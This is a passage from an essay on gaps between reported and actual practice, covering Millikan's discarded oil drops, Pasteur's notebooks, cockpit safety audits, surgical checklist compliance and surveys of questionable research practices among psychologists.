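This explains many of the exclusions but not all. According to *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*, Millikan had already worked out the charge on many of the drops he rejected, and in a few cases he seems to have had no reason except that the charge looked wrong. The paper treats those few cases as apparent fraud, but concedes that there is no sharp line between sensible and dishonest reasons for discarding data. Goodstein's reading of the disputed sentence is also hard to apply to Millikan's 1917 book *The Electron*, where he repeated the claim and added "no single drop being omitted".

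### What the missing drops changed

The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin recalculated e using various combinations of the data, including drops that Millikan had excluded, and found that the value barely changed. The SHiPS Resource Center concludes from his work that the selection at most gave a false impression of how much the measurements varied, and so of the statistical precision of the average.

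In an invented example, nine drops give values of 4.6, 4.7, 4.7, 4.8, 4.8, 4.8, 4.9, 4.9 and 5.0. Their mean is 4.8, with a standard error of 0.041. If the experimenter discards the lowest and highest values, the mean is still 4.8 but the standard error falls by about a quarter, to 0.031, so the result appears more certain.

Millikan's value for the electron's charge, 1.592 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, was slightly below the accepted 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹, probably because he used too low a figure for the viscosity of air. The calculated charge varies as the viscosity to the power 3/2, so a viscosity about 0.4% too low makes every charge about 0.6% too low, which is the size of his error. Including the drops he excluded could not have corrected the error, because their charges would have been too low for the same reason.

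*Generalized Universal Inference on Risk Minimizers* (2024), a statistics paper, puts Millikan's estimate roughly 14 standard errors below the true value, partly because he cherry-picked his data. It suggests that wider error bars might have led later researchers to the right value sooner. However, the reanalysis applies a more cautious interval calculation only to the drops Millikan published, so it cannot isolate the effect of excluding the others. Fourteen standard errors also implies a standard error of about 0.0007, whereas Millikan published a margin of about 0.003, which allowed for uncertainties in his instruments and in the viscosity of air. His estimate was off by a little over three times that margin. He was still overconfident, but the exclusions can explain only part of his overconfidence.

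The same statistics paper quotes the physicist Richard Feynman's account of what came next. He said that experimenters looked hard for a mistake when their value was well above Millikan's, and less hard when it was close to his. If so, they too selected their data by the answer, although they may have had a technical reason for discarding each result.

The evidence supports the accusation that Millikan misdescribed his method, but not the stronger one that he manufactured the unit of charge or its value. He told readers that he had not selected his drops when he had, and he later repeated this more emphatically. This mattered most to readers who took Ehrenhaft seriously, since they would have wanted to see the drops with awkward charges. The Online Ethics Center observes that some commentators seem to excuse Millikan because he consistently got the right answer. But readers in 1913 did not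 know the right answer, and they needed an accurate account of the selection to judge how far to trust his.

### Pasteur's notebooks

In 1878 Louis Pasteur asked his son-in-law never to show his laboratory notebooks to anyone. His grandson gave 152 of them to the French National Library in 1964, and several historians then compared them with what Pasteur had published. Cavaillon and Legout (2022), in *Louis Pasteur*, consider the most accomplished of these studies to be that of the American historian Gerald Geison, who published *The Private Science of Louis Pasteur* in 1995.

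Geison's best-documented example is a public trial of an anthrax vaccine at Pouilly-le-Fort in 1881. Pasteur's team vaccinated 24 sheep and a goat, left the same number unvaccinated, and injected all of them with virulent anthrax on 31 May. Two days later the unvaccinated animals were dead or dying and the vaccinated ones were well, apart from one pregnant ewe. Pasteur had been promoting vaccines that he weakened by exposing the bacteria to air, but Geison established from the notebooks that the trial used a different vaccine, which Pasteur's collaborator Charles Chamberland had prepared with potassium dichromate. Pasteur reported the trial's success to the Academy of Sciences on 13 June without specifying which vaccine he had used. Geison called this a significant element of deception.

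Max Perutz, a molecular biologist and Nobel laureate, attacked the book in The New York Review of Books in December 1995. He pointed out that Pasteur never publicly claimed to have used the air-treated vaccine in the trial. Since air and dichromate are both oxidising agents, he thought they weakened the bacteria in essentially the same way and the difference did not matter. Farmers later used the air-treated vaccine on millions of sheep, whose mortality from anthrax fell from 9% to 1%.

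Pasteur himself apparently thought the difference important, which weakens the defence based on chemical similarity. Cavaillon and Legout quote him forbidding his collaborators to publish their work with antiseptics while he was alive until they had weakened the bacterium with oxygen. He also had a rival, the veterinarian Henri Toussaint, who had already protected sheep with a vaccine treated with an antiseptic. An accurate report would have drawn attention to the resemblance. Perutz answered that Toussaint's treatment killed the bacteria whereas Chamberland's left them alive, but Geison replied that this depends on the concentration.

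The vaccine worked at Pouilly-le-Fort, but it is less clear what the trial was evidence for. A farmer who read about it would have assumed that it tested the air-treated vaccine, when it had tested another preparation. The later success with millions of sheep somewhat supports Perutz's case, but *Wanted, an Anthrax vaccine* lists the nature of the vaccine that Pasteur's laboratory supplied to farmers as an open question.

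The argument over rabies was partly about whether Pasteur should have treated Joseph Meister, a nine-year-old whom a dog had bitten 14 times. In July 1885 Pasteur had doctors inject the boy with his new vaccine. Geison argued that Pasteur's evidence from dogs was ambiguous and the decision reckless. Perutz answered that Pasteur's earlier failures involved a different order of injections. Pasteur had since reversed the order in a new group of dogs, none of which developed rabies, and their last injections were 27 days before the boy's first. In his reply in The New York Review of Books, Geison complained that Perutz had taken these facts from Geison's own research and cared only whether the vaccines worked. Nobody can know whether Meister would have fallen ill without treatment. Perutz said that he would have defended the decision even if the boy had died, because experience had shown such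 bites to be fatal. This is a reasonable defence of treating Meister, but Pasteur could still have published a misleading account of the research behind the vaccine.

The notebooks also show how Pasteur treated contrary results. He told an audience at the Sorbonne that he had approached the question of spontaneous generation "without preconceived idea", but he disregarded many of his own experiments in which life seemed to appear in sterilised liquids. When the biologist Félix Pouchet found growth in boiled hay infusions high in the Pyrenees, Pasteur blamed sloppy preparation and did not repeat the experiment with hay. Pouchet's preparation turned out to be sound. Fourteen years later, researchers discovered that hay contains bacterial spores that survive boiling. Pasteur's theory was still correct, but he had wrongly explained Pouchet's result and might have found the spores himself if he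 had repeated the experiment with hay.

Perutz thought Pasteur was right not to waste time looking for the error. According to a letter from the Yale scientist William Summers in The New York Review of Books, Geison blamed a simplistic idea of scientific method rather than Pasteur. Perutz and Geison agreed that scientists rarely follow the methods that philosophers prescribe. But Pasteur had told the public that he had no preconceived idea, and his notebooks make that very hard to believe.

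### When a tidy reconstruction is honest

In a BBC talk, the British biologist Peter Medawar argued that almost every scientific paper misdescribes the research behind it. Medawar (1964), in *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, meant that papers misrepresent "the processes of thought" that led to the work, not that they misrepresent facts. A conventional paper presents the observations first and the interpretation last, as if the scientist had collected facts with an open mind and then noticed what they implied. Medawar thought that scientists begin with a hypothesis, which tells them what to observe, so the discussion should come first. *Revisiting "Is the scientific paper a fraud?"* (Howitt and Wilson, 2014) adds that the formal structure leaves scientists no room to explain how they reached their conclusions.

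Readers who are scientists themselves know the convention, so it probably deceives few of them. Medawar's remedy of reordering the sections to put the hypothesis first could allow a scientist to pretend to have predicted something he noticed only afterwards. A protocol registered before the data exist would expose the pretence.

Parnas and Clements (1986) give a well-known defence of the tidy account in software engineering, *A rational design process: How and why to fake it*. They describe an ideal in which designers derive a program step by step from a precise statement of requirements. They argue that no real project can work like this, because customers do not know exactly what they want, designers discover important facts only when they start building, and people make mistakes. They still recommend following the ideal as closely as possible and writing the documents it would have produced.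 Whenever the designers change their minds, they correct all the affected documents, so that the final set describes the finished program as if they had followed the ideal process throughout.

They compare this with mathematics, where a first proof is often long and clumsy. The mathematician publishes a better one because readers want to know whether the theorem is true, not how he found it. Reviewers can also use the documents to criticise the design before anyone writes the code, and a programmer who has to modify the system years later can find out why it was designed that way. According to a lecture slide from the University of Washington's *Rational design process*, designers who cannot produce such a reconstruction probably have a muddled design.

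The proposal is less dishonest than the word "fake" suggests. Parnas and Clements want the documents to describe the product accurately, and want designers to record the alternatives they considered and their reasons for rejecting them. Millikan left this information out. Under their approach, his paper could have omitted the false starts of 1911, but it would have listed the 49 drops from the period it covered and explained what was wrong with each.

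Whether such a reconstruction misleads depends on what the reader needs to infer from it. A maintenance programmer wants to know what a module does and can check the document against the code, so it makes no difference to him whether the designer wrote the explanation before or after the module. A physicist reading a standard error needs to know whether anyone removed measurements for being too far from the mean, because the calculation assumes that nobody did, and he cannot check this from the published values.

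The same design file can inform one reader and mislead another. Suppose that engineers choose a valve because it is cheap and later write a hazard analysis concluding that it is safe. If the analysis is sound, someone who maintains the valve can rely on it. But a regulator may take the file as evidence that the company analyses hazards before it makes decisions, and that an unfavourable analysis would have ruled out the valve. Unless the file gives the real dates, it will mislead him about this. Engineers can easily avoid the problem by keeping the old versions alongside the tidy one.

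### What archives leave out

A notebook often records a decision without the reason for it. Millikan could have abandoned a drop because an air current pushed it sideways, and seen no need to write down why. A historian who finds only an abandoned row of figures cannot tell whether this happened or Millikan disliked the numbers. His comments can also be ambiguous. "Error high will not use" may be his reason for rejecting the drop, or the high error may have led him to look for a fault, which he found but did not describe.

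Private notes are also accounts, so Gilbert and Mulkay's objection to interviews applies to them too, though less strongly. Millikan had publication in mind when he wrote that a drop was beautiful, but he was not trying to persuade a historian, and he recorded the times and voltages before he had calculated the charge. Evidence from other people can strengthen the record, as the laboratory technician's recollections do for Pasteur's notebooks on the dichromate vaccine.

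Some questions remain unanswered because the records are gone. Only two of Millikan's oil-drop notebooks survive, and the Caltech Archives have put facsimiles online as *Robert A. Millikan Oil Drop Experiment Notebooks*. Pasteur's family kept his notebooks, which became public only because his grandson overrode his wishes. Historians depend on what people chose to keep and release, whereas an official inquiry, such as the one into the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, can demand documents.

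Surviving notebooks also cannot show how common unreported departures are, because they are not a representative sample. Libraries preserve the papers of famous scientists far more often than those of ordinary ones, and the notebooks of most of Millikan's and Pasteur's contemporaries are gone. Historians have more reason to spend years on a notebook if they suspect that it contradicts a celebrated publication. The mismatches in Millikan's and Pasteur's notebooks show only that eminent scientists sometimes misdescribed their procedure.

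## Direct observation in laboratories, cockpits and hospitals

Scientists record in their notebooks what they think is worth writing down, and in interviews they report what they remember and are willing to say. An observer present during the work can notice some of what both the notebooks and the interviews leave out. Researchers have done this in laboratories, cockpits and operating theatres, usually at a few sites and with the knowledge of the people they were watching.

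### Laboratory meetings

Kevin Dunbar, a psychologist then at McGill University, spent a year in four molecular biology laboratories at a major American university. He decided that the weekly laboratory meeting was the best place to record scientists' reasoning, because one member presents recent results and the others ask questions, so people say aloud much of what they would otherwise only think. *How scientists think* describes how Dunbar interviewed the presenter before each meeting, taped the meeting, and interviewed the presenter again afterwards to check for any change of mind.

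Dunbar found that scientists often could not remember how they had arrived at an idea. They used 99 analogies in 16 of the meetings, all but two from within biology, and could rarely recall them when he asked later. He thought many of these analogies would never reach a notebook, so a historian working from archives would miss them too.

Dunbar and his student Lisa Baker then classified every result reported at four meetings of one laboratory. The scientists reported six experiments with 70 conditions in total. They had made no prediction for 30 of the conditions, and 18 of their predictions for the other 40 (45%) were wrong. Times Higher Education reported that more than half of the experiments in six years of Dunbar's recordings gave unexpected results. That figure counts experiments rather than conditions, and an experiment with more conditions has more chances to produce an unexpected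 result.

These biologists had 176 exchanges about the 18 unexpected results and only 23 about the 22 expected ones. The advocates whom the Apollo scientists described to Mitroff would have passed quickly over the unexpected results. Ten of the surprises differed in kind from what the scientist expected, and eight of those ten led someone to propose a new hypothesis. The remaining eight surprises differed only in degree, for instance because an effect was much larger than predicted.

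A group can pay attention to a result and still be reluctant to accept it, since it can spend an hour discussing what might have gone wrong with the equipment. *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Jonathan Fugelsang, Dunbar and two colleagues, 2004), a later analysis of laboratory recordings, found that scientists usually blamed the method first. They began to revise the theory when the same kind of result kept coming back after they had changed the procedure. Blaming the method meant giving up an auxiliary hypothesis, which Popper allowed as long as others can test the excuse. Repeating the experiment with a different procedure does test it.

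Dunbar also found that the biologists ignored a surprising result if it came early in a project and contradicted only an assumption they had made to get the experiment to work. They took notice of an early result that contradicted a central assumption of the field, and late in a project they took notice of any surprise. This seems a sensible way to spend time, because an experiment that nobody has got working yet is poor evidence. But it leaves scientists some latitude, since they decide which assumptions are minor and when the early stage is over.

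Colleagues limited that latitude. At one meeting, a postdoctoral researcher in an HIV laboratory presented five sets of findings and drew 11 conclusions, and the others narrowed, extended, replaced or rejected seven of them. The blog post *how real science labs work* (2014) quotes Dunbar as reporting that questions from colleagues were a potent cause of conceptual change, and that less experienced scientists were more willing to hold on to a hypothesis. This is hard to reconcile with the Apollo interviews, in which the three scientists whom everyone called stubborn were famous. But those men had defended their theories in public for years, whereas Dunbar mostly watched people discuss working hypotheses that they could drop the following week without embarrassment.

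His sample probably makes science look better than it is. He chose the laboratories because distinguished scientists ran them, and the count of unexpected results comes from a laboratory with 22 postdoctoral fellows, any of whom could object. A student working alone for an inattentive supervisor has nobody to raise objections. The recordings also cannot show which failed predictions the scientists later mentioned in print.

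The French philosopher and sociologist Bruno Latour spent nearly two years in the mid-1970s watching a laboratory at the Salk Institute in California, and wrote *Laboratory Life* (1979) with the British sociologist Steve Woolgar. They noticed that scientists first state a new claim with qualifications, such as who measured it, which test they used and how far to trust them. As colleagues come to accept the claim, they repeat it with fewer qualifications, until they state it as a plain fact about a hormone and no longer mention the choices behind it. Usually no one means to deceive, but a reader of the final paper cannot tell at how many points the scientists might have decided differently. Latour and Woolgar also argued that laboratories construct facts, a much bolder thesis that does not follow from the disappearance of the qualifications.

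### Observers in the cockpit

Airlines and regulators regularly examine pilots in flight, but a pilot who knows the checklist will use it when his job may depend on it. The Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) is an attempt to see what pilots do when they are not being examined. *Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) traces it to a programme in the 1990s in which the University of Texas put trained observers in the spare cockpit seat on 480 routine Delta Air Lines flights. The US aviation regulator's advisory circular *AC 120-90* (FAA, 2006) defines confidentiality and a guarantee against penalties as fundamental to the process. Crews may refuse an observer, and management and the pilots' association sponsor the audit jointly.

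The observer records each error in a fixed scheme:

1. He assigns the error to one of five types. One of them, intentional noncompliance, means that the crew knowingly skipped or shortened something the rules required.
2. He records the response. The crew may catch the error in time, make it worse, or do nothing because they missed or ignored it.
3. He records the outcome. The error may have no effect, lead to another error, or put the aircraft in an "undesired state", such as an unstable approach, that adds avoidable risk.

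In one case, a first officer ran the after-takeoff checklist from memory. The captain noticed but said nothing, and the first officer forgot to retract the landing gear. The observer coded the checklist error as intentional noncompliance that the crew ignored and that led to another error.

In *Culture, Error, and Crew Resource Management*, Helmreich, Wilhelm and colleagues report audits of about 320 flights at three airlines in 1997 and 1998. Observers saw at least one error on 64% of the flights. They counted an error as consequential if it led to another error or to an undesired state.

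| Type of error | Share of all errors | Share of that type with consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional noncompliance | 54% | 2% |
| Procedural slip or mistake | 29% | 23% |
| Communication | 6% | 13% |
| Poor operational decision | 6% | 43% |
| Lack of proficiency | 5% | 69% |

Deliberate departures from procedure made up more than half of the errors but only about 7% of those with consequences. Helmreich and his co-authors concluded that pilots show good judgement in choosing which rules to break.

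The numbers are too small to support that. At the reported average of 1.84 errors a flight, the audits covered roughly 320 deliberate departures from procedure, of which about six had consequences. Many cockpit rules exist to prevent rare disasters, and a sample of this size provides little evidence about those. If a departure causes an accident with probability p, the chance of seeing no accident in n departures is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 320, this exceeds 5% when p is below about 0.9%, so a record with no accidents would be compatible with one accident in every 110 departures, which no airline could tolerate. An observer on any of the Bedford crew's earlier flights would have coded the skipped control check as inconsequential.

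Deliberate departures also look less harmless in later audits. By 2013 the LOSA archive held more than 20,000 flights from over 70 airlines, and observers had recorded intentional noncompliance on 49% of them. James Klinect, whose company runs the audits, told a safety conference that about 20% of these errors were mismanaged, meaning they had bad outcomes. This is ten times the earlier figure, and it is hard to say why. The archive covers many more airlines, and Klinect described the errors as "linked to other errors", which may be a looser test than having caused them.

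Klinect also reported that crews who deliberately broke a rule made more unintentional errors. Flights with no intentional noncompliance averaged 2.1 such errors, those with one instance averaged 3.9, and those with two or more averaged 7.5. All three groups faced about the same number of external threats, such as bad weather, so the difference wasn't simply due to easier trips. But this doesn't establish that breaking rules causes errors, because a careless crew will probably do more of both, and a sharp-eyed observer will record more of both.

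Observers can't see a crew's intentions, so they have to infer them. Some crews make this easy by announcing that they are about to break a rule. In other cases observers infer intent from repetition. If a crew misses the same required call four or five times in one phase of flight, they code the missed calls together as one intentional error. Klinect admitted that this method is imperfect, and it presumably counts some cases of forgetfulness or ignorance as violations. *The link between safety attitudes and observed performance in flight operations* describes calibrating the observers to 0.80 or higher. This gives some protection against individual quirks, but it can't rule out a mistaken coding rule that all the observers share.

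In one of Klinect's examples, air traffic control told the crew of a Boeing 777 on approach to keep to 160 knots. The captain instructed the first officer to ignore this so that the aircraft would be stable sooner, and they slowed towards 126 knots. The first officer offered to return to the assigned speed, but the captain refused. He never told the controller, who was presumably relying on that speed to space the traffic. An observer who checked only whether the two pilots communicated would have missed this omission.

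The rates also vary too much for a single figure to describe airline pilots. Helmreich, Klinect and Wilhelm (1999), in *Models of Threat, Error, and CRM in Flight Operations*, compared four fleets within one airline and found that intentional noncompliance made up between 17% and 53% of errors. They warned against treating their database as an industry norm. Among the airlines studied, the one with the most errors per flight (2.5) had the smallest share with consequences (7%). That works out to about 0.18 consequential errors per flight, close to the roughly 0.15 at the airline with the fewest errors. The number of departures from procedure at an airline is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous they are.

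### Surgical checklists on paper and in the theatre

Surgeons borrowed the checklist from aviation. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items in three parts: a sign-in before the anaesthetic, a time-out before the first incision, and a sign-out before the surgeon leaves. In 2009 a study of eight hospitals in different countries reported that the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after teams adopted it. From July 2010 the Canadian province of Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist.

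Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, used this as a natural experiment. They asked each hospital when it had introduced the checklist, then compared patients from three-month periods before and after that date, leaving a gap of three months on either side. The 101 hospitals carried out 109,341 procedures in the first period and 106,370 in the second. After adjustment for age, illness, type of operation and other factors, the risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The result is compatible with a reduction of up to a fifth in the odds of death, but hardly with the halving that the 2009 study found.

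Reported compliance with the surgical safety checklist across Ontario was 92% in the spring of 2010 and never fell below 98% afterwards. The headline of The Hospitalist's article, *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, reflects the doubts of Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote an editorial to accompany the study. In their reply to critics, *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach and colleagues explain that a coordinator decides whether a team completed the checklist, and that the coordinator is often the circulating nurse, who is a member of the team. The best-known figures, of 99% or 100% at nearly all large community hospitals, date from 2013, more than a year after the last period in which they had counted deaths.

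The Ontario result has two main possible explanations. Teams may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks (policy–practice decoupling), or they may have done the checks, but the checks may save fewer lives than people had hoped (means–ends decoupling). Urbach and his co-authors complained that few of their critics considered the second explanation, and pointed out that many of the items, such as confirming the patient's identity, had been standard practice for years. Their data cannot show which explanation is right, because nobody watched the operations.

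Results from a Dutch hospital appear to support the first explanation, but they exaggerate the checklist's benefit. After the checklist became compulsory, teams fully completed it in only 39% of operations, and mortality fell only among patients whose checklist was complete. This comparison is skewed because staff tended to omit the checklist in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die anyway. That tendency is not universal. *Compliance with Surgical Safety Checklist completion in the operating room* (Melekie and Getahun, 2015) found that an Ethiopian hospital used the checklist in 39.7% of 282 operations, and most of those were emergencies.

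Researchers can measure the gap more directly by comparing records with observations of the same operations. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, published in 2025, compared the two for 45 gynaecological operations in one Danish operating theatre with permanent video recording. Staff completed 89% of the checklist items according to the patients' electronic records, but only 47% according to the video. Yet every team carried out a sign-in and a time-out, and 80% carried out a sign-out.

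A hospital that counts only whether the team used the checklist could therefore truthfully report near-perfect compliance even if staff skipped half the items. Ontario's indicator counted operations, not items, so its 98% and the Danish 47% need not conflict. The Danish records, however, marked items as completed when staff had not completed them, and anyone relying on those records would have had no way to tell.

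Close reading of paper records can also reveal part of this. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* found the form in the charts of 93% of gynaecological patients, but staff had ticked every item in only 22%. It also cites an Australian study in which teams used the checklist at the start of surgery in 99% of cases and at the end in 2%. The checklist's design may explain some of this noncompliance, because the sign-in and time-out come before the anaesthetic and the incision, whereas no step in the patient's treatment has to wait for the sign-out.

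Other studies reached similar conclusions but add less. In *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) collected 854 direct observations from ten hospitals that had reported the checklist as standard practice, and found lapses that differed between surgical specialties. In *Mining the Gap*, Turley and Brindle (2026) discuss research by Rennie and colleagues that found a gap between reported and observed time-outs in a Belgian vascular surgery team. They write that what clinicians "say and believe they do" can differ greatly from what they do. For example, a nurse who ticks a box from habit may believe the team did the check, so disciplining her for dishonesty would not address the problem.

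### The effect of being watched

People tend to perform better when they know that someone is studying them, which social scientists call the Hawthorne effect. Urbach and his co-authors suggest that it may explain some of the striking early results for surgical checklists, since the hospitals in those studies knew what the researchers were testing. A surgeon who pauses for a time-out because a researcher is present may also be more careful about everything else, and the researchers would then attribute the effect of that extra care to the checklist.

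The same effect makes observed departures from procedure more convincing. If the Danish teams were more careful because they were being filmed, they completed fewer than 47% of the items when they were not. Pilots who skip a checklist in front of an observer presumably also skip it when no observer is there. LOSA's error count is probably also too low because observers on long flights usually rested during the cruise.

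Removing the threat of punishment measurably changes what observers see. In one fleet of one airline, LOSA observers often saw crews leave the checklist unfinished or not use it at all. Neither the airline's own check flights nor FAA inspections had suggested a problem. Evidently the crews could follow the procedure when an examiner was present, and an inspector who saw only those flights would have reported that they usually followed it.

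Crews agree to LOSA only because they are guaranteed that nobody will use the observations against them, so an airline learns that 49% of flights include a deliberate violation but not which pilots committed them. Crews who volunteer may also differ from those who refuse. These limits are acceptable for research on declared procedures, but a passenger or regulator who wants to know about a particular crew needs something like the flight recorder data that showed the Bedford pilots had not followed procedure.

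Small samples also limit the laboratory and hospital studies. The Danish researchers give a fairly narrow margin for their 47%, from 43% to 50%, because the 45 operations contained hundreds of checklist items. That margin covers only chance variation within one theatre over three months. Differences between theatres could easily be larger, as they were between fleets at a single airline.

### Rules as limits and rules as resources

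When observers find widespread noncompliance, managers have to decide whether to correct people's behaviour or the rule. The safety researchers Andrew Hale and David Borys reviewed a large literature on this question in *Working to Rule, or Working Safely?* (2013) and found two models underlying it.

In the first model, experts work out the safe way to do a job in advance and write it down. The rules limit what workers may do, and violations are faults to detect and suppress. In the second model, no written rule can foresee every situation, so workers who know the job have to adapt the rules. They use rules as a resource, and their competence includes knowing when a rule does not fit. Hale and Borys thought that each model captures something the other misses, and that organisations should keep monitoring how people use their rules and involve those people in changing them.

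Safety researchers make a related distinction between work-as-imagined, which is the job as designers, managers and rule-writers picture it, and work-as-done, which is what people do when the drawing is out of date or the right tool is missing. The difference between them is not a measure of misconduct, since the imagined version may be wrong.

The US Air Force's Air Mobility Command followed this reasoning when it examined 700 LOSA observations from 2019 to 2023. *What Intentional Non-Compliance Tells Us About System Safety* (Cord and Powell, 2024) reports that 40% of the flights included at least one intentional departure and 10% included one that the crew mismanaged. Cord and Powell propose treating such departures as a sign of a flawed process, and say the findings led the command to simplify checklists and change procedures. Cord was a safety officer in the command and Powell was its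 LOSA contractor, so both had an interest in describing the programme as useful. They give no figures for compliance after the changes.

Not every violation supports this conclusion. The G-IV pilots' unapproved way of freeing a jammed gust lock solved a real problem on the ground, but they could not learn from using it there that it was unreliable at takeoff speed. Workers can judge a rule well when they often see what happens without it. They get no such practice with a rule meant to prevent something that happens once in a million flights, and the first model is much more convincing there. Helmreich and his co-authors thought that a high rate of noncompliance usually has two causes, complacent crews and badly designed procedures. They also warned that adding procedures may itself reduce compliance, because each one then seems less important.

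Mathilde Bourrier, a sociologist, found that how easily a plant changes its rules can affect whether workers break them. In the 1990s she compared maintenance at French and American nuclear power plants during planned shutdowns, when crews have to finish thousands of tasks in a few weeks. Crews often find that a procedure does not fit the equipment. At Diablo Canyon in California, workers were supposed to stop when this happened, and the plant kept staff available to amend the procedure quickly. Workers there largely followed procedures to the letter. Getting a change approved was harder at the French plants, so workers there more often made their own adjustments without reporting them.

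Strict rules and workers' knowledge were therefore compatible at Diablo Canyon because the plant paid staff to connect the two. The speed of amendment is a plausible explanation because, without a quick amendment, a mechanic with a deadline and a procedure that cannot work has to either delay the job or depart from the procedure without telling anyone. It may not be the whole explanation, since the comparison involves only a handful of plants, which also differed in regulation, labour relations and the use of contractors.

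A quick amendment also changes a rule just when the rule gets in the way, which is normally a reason for suspicion. Much depends on who approves it. A later reader can see what the crew did and why if an engineer with no stake in the schedule checks the change and records the reason. But if a supervisor who is behind schedule can approve it himself, the plant may comply perfectly on paper and be no better protected than before.

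## Surveys and experiments on how scientists treat rules and contrary results

Observers can watch only a few laboratories or cockpits, so they cannot tell how common departures from procedure are across a profession. A questionnaire can reach thousands of scientists. In an experiment, researchers can give different people the same evidence with one detail changed, to learn what makes them treat a result differently. But both methods are further removed from the work itself than direct observation is.

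### What scientists endorse and what they see others do

Anderson, Martinson and De Vries (2007), in *Normative dissonance in science*, analysed questionnaire answers from 3,247 early-career and mid-career scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health. The questionnaire, which roughly half of the recipients returned, covered Merton's norms and the opposing counter-norms. According to BITSS's *How closely do we conform to Merton’s norms?*, scientists reported whether they agreed with a norm, how far they followed it themselves, and how far they thought other scientists did.

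Most respondents subscribed to the norms. The gap between the norms they endorsed and the behaviour they reported was largest for other scientists, whose typical behaviour they rated on average as closer to the counter-norms. A later Dutch survey, *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022), found a similar gap. On a scale from 1 to 7, researchers scored 6.1 for their own support of scientific norms but gave their peers 4.2 for following them.

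If the American respondents were typical and everyone answered accurately, their average report about themselves would match their average report about others. A mismatch means some answers are wrong or the worst offenders did not reply. Scientists have a motive to flatter themselves, even in anonymous surveys. They also know their own reasons for taking a shortcut, but often don't know a colleague's.

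Gossip can widen the gap between scientists' reports about themselves and their reports about colleagues, even if no one lies. Suppose one member of a department of 20 hides data from competitors and the other 19 hear about it. All 19 can truthfully report a colleague who breaks the norm, although only 5% of the department does. Self-reports are therefore probably too favourable and reports about others too harsh. The true rate may lie between the two, though not necessarily, because colleagues also miss many breaches.

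The results also depend on which norms the questionnaire includes. Anderson, Ronning and colleagues used focus groups as well as the national survey in *Extending the Mertonian Norms* (2010), and argued for adding two more pairs to the list. One pair contrasts judging research by its quality with judging it by its quantity.

### Admitting to questionable practices

Asking about specific acts leaves less room for interpretation than asking about norms. For *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices*, John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) emailed 5,964 psychologists at major US universities and received 2,155 responses. They asked about ten practices, such as leaving out studies that did not work, and nine of the ten fall short of outright fraud.

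To encourage honesty, they told one group that they would donate to a charity of the respondent's choice, and that the amount would depend on how truthful his answers were. The survey was anonymous, so they could not check any answer. Instead they used an algorithm that Prelec had devised, called the Bayesian truth serum:

1. Each respondent says whether he has engaged in a practice. He also estimates what share of psychologists have done so, and what share of those would admit it.
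2. The algorithm compares the share of respondents who actually gave an answer, x, with the average share that respondents predicted, y.
3. The respondent's answer earns log₂(x / y), so it scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. He earns more for accurate predictions.
4. A higher score means a larger donation.

Suppose that 40% of respondents admit to a practice, but the average prediction was 30%. Admitting it scores log₂(0.40/0.30), or about 0.42, while denying it scores log₂(0.60/0.70), or about −0.22. People who have done something tend to think it more common than other people do. A psychologist who has dropped a failed study should therefore expect the average prediction to be too low, which makes an honest "yes" the best answer as long as most others are honest. Few respondents can have worked this out, since they received only a link to the article describing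 the algorithm. Their belief that lying would cost the charity money is probably what mattered.

| Practice | Admitted, no incentive | Admitted, with incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting all of a study's outcome measures | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Selectively reporting studies that "worked" | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Reporting an unexpected finding as predicted from the start | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopping data collection early on reaching the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
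| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Only the differences for unexpected findings and early stopping were statistically significant after correction for testing ten practices. John and her co-authors concluded that the incentive had more effect on less defensible practices. That pattern depends a good deal on the result for falsification, which at most about 37 people can have admitted to.

They then estimated how many psychologists had engaged in each practice by taking the geometric mean of the admission rate and two figures based on respondents' guesses about their colleagues. This gave 9% for falsifying data, and a Dutch newspaper reported that one in ten psychologists falsifies research data. Since only 1.7% admitted it, the geometric mean of the other two figures must have been about 21%. The newspaper's claim therefore rested mainly on psychologists' suspicions of each other, which are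 the answers most likely to be too harsh.

Respondents to the survey also tended to excuse their own conduct. Those who admitted a practice rated its defensibility at 1.70 on average, where 0 means indefensible and 2 means defensible. In a follow-up, 504 respondents rated the same practices in general, and the averages for different branches of psychology were mostly between 0.5 and 0.75. Part of this difference arises because people who think a practice is acceptable are more likely to engage in it, and only people who admitted a practice gave the first set of ratings.

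### How often, and what counts

Fiedler and Schwarz (2015), in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, objected that several of the questions would implicate researchers who had done nothing wrong. A careful psychologist may compute dozens of subsidiary measures that no journal would print, and must then admit to not reporting them all. Researchers also routinely run pilot studies that fail and leave them out of the paper.

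Their more serious objection was that John and her co-authors had asked whether people had ever done something, and then written as if the answers measured how common it was. Nearly everyone has been inside a church, but that does not tell us how many people attend one. The prevalence of a practice across all findings is

share of researchers who have ever done it × average share of their findings affected.

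Fiedler and Schwarz reworded seven of the ten questions, then asked 1,138 German psychologists whether they had ever used each practice and how often they used it. Forty-seven percent admitted that they had claimed at least once to have predicted an unexpected result, but the estimated prevalence of this practice was 10%. Across all ten practices, admission rates were about five times as high as prevalence.

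The distinction is sound, but which number matters depends on the purpose. The first is more useful for judging whether psychologists keep to a rule they profess, and it is what John and her co-authors said they were estimating. Someone deciding how far to trust the next paper he reads needs the second. Ambiguous wording cannot fully explain the results either. Among the Germans, 47% had presented a surprise as a prediction, compared with 35% of the Americans, and Fiedler and Schwarz had hardly changed that question. When Italian psychologists later answered the original questions, 47.9% admitted leaving out outcome measures, which is lower than the American rate but still nearly half.

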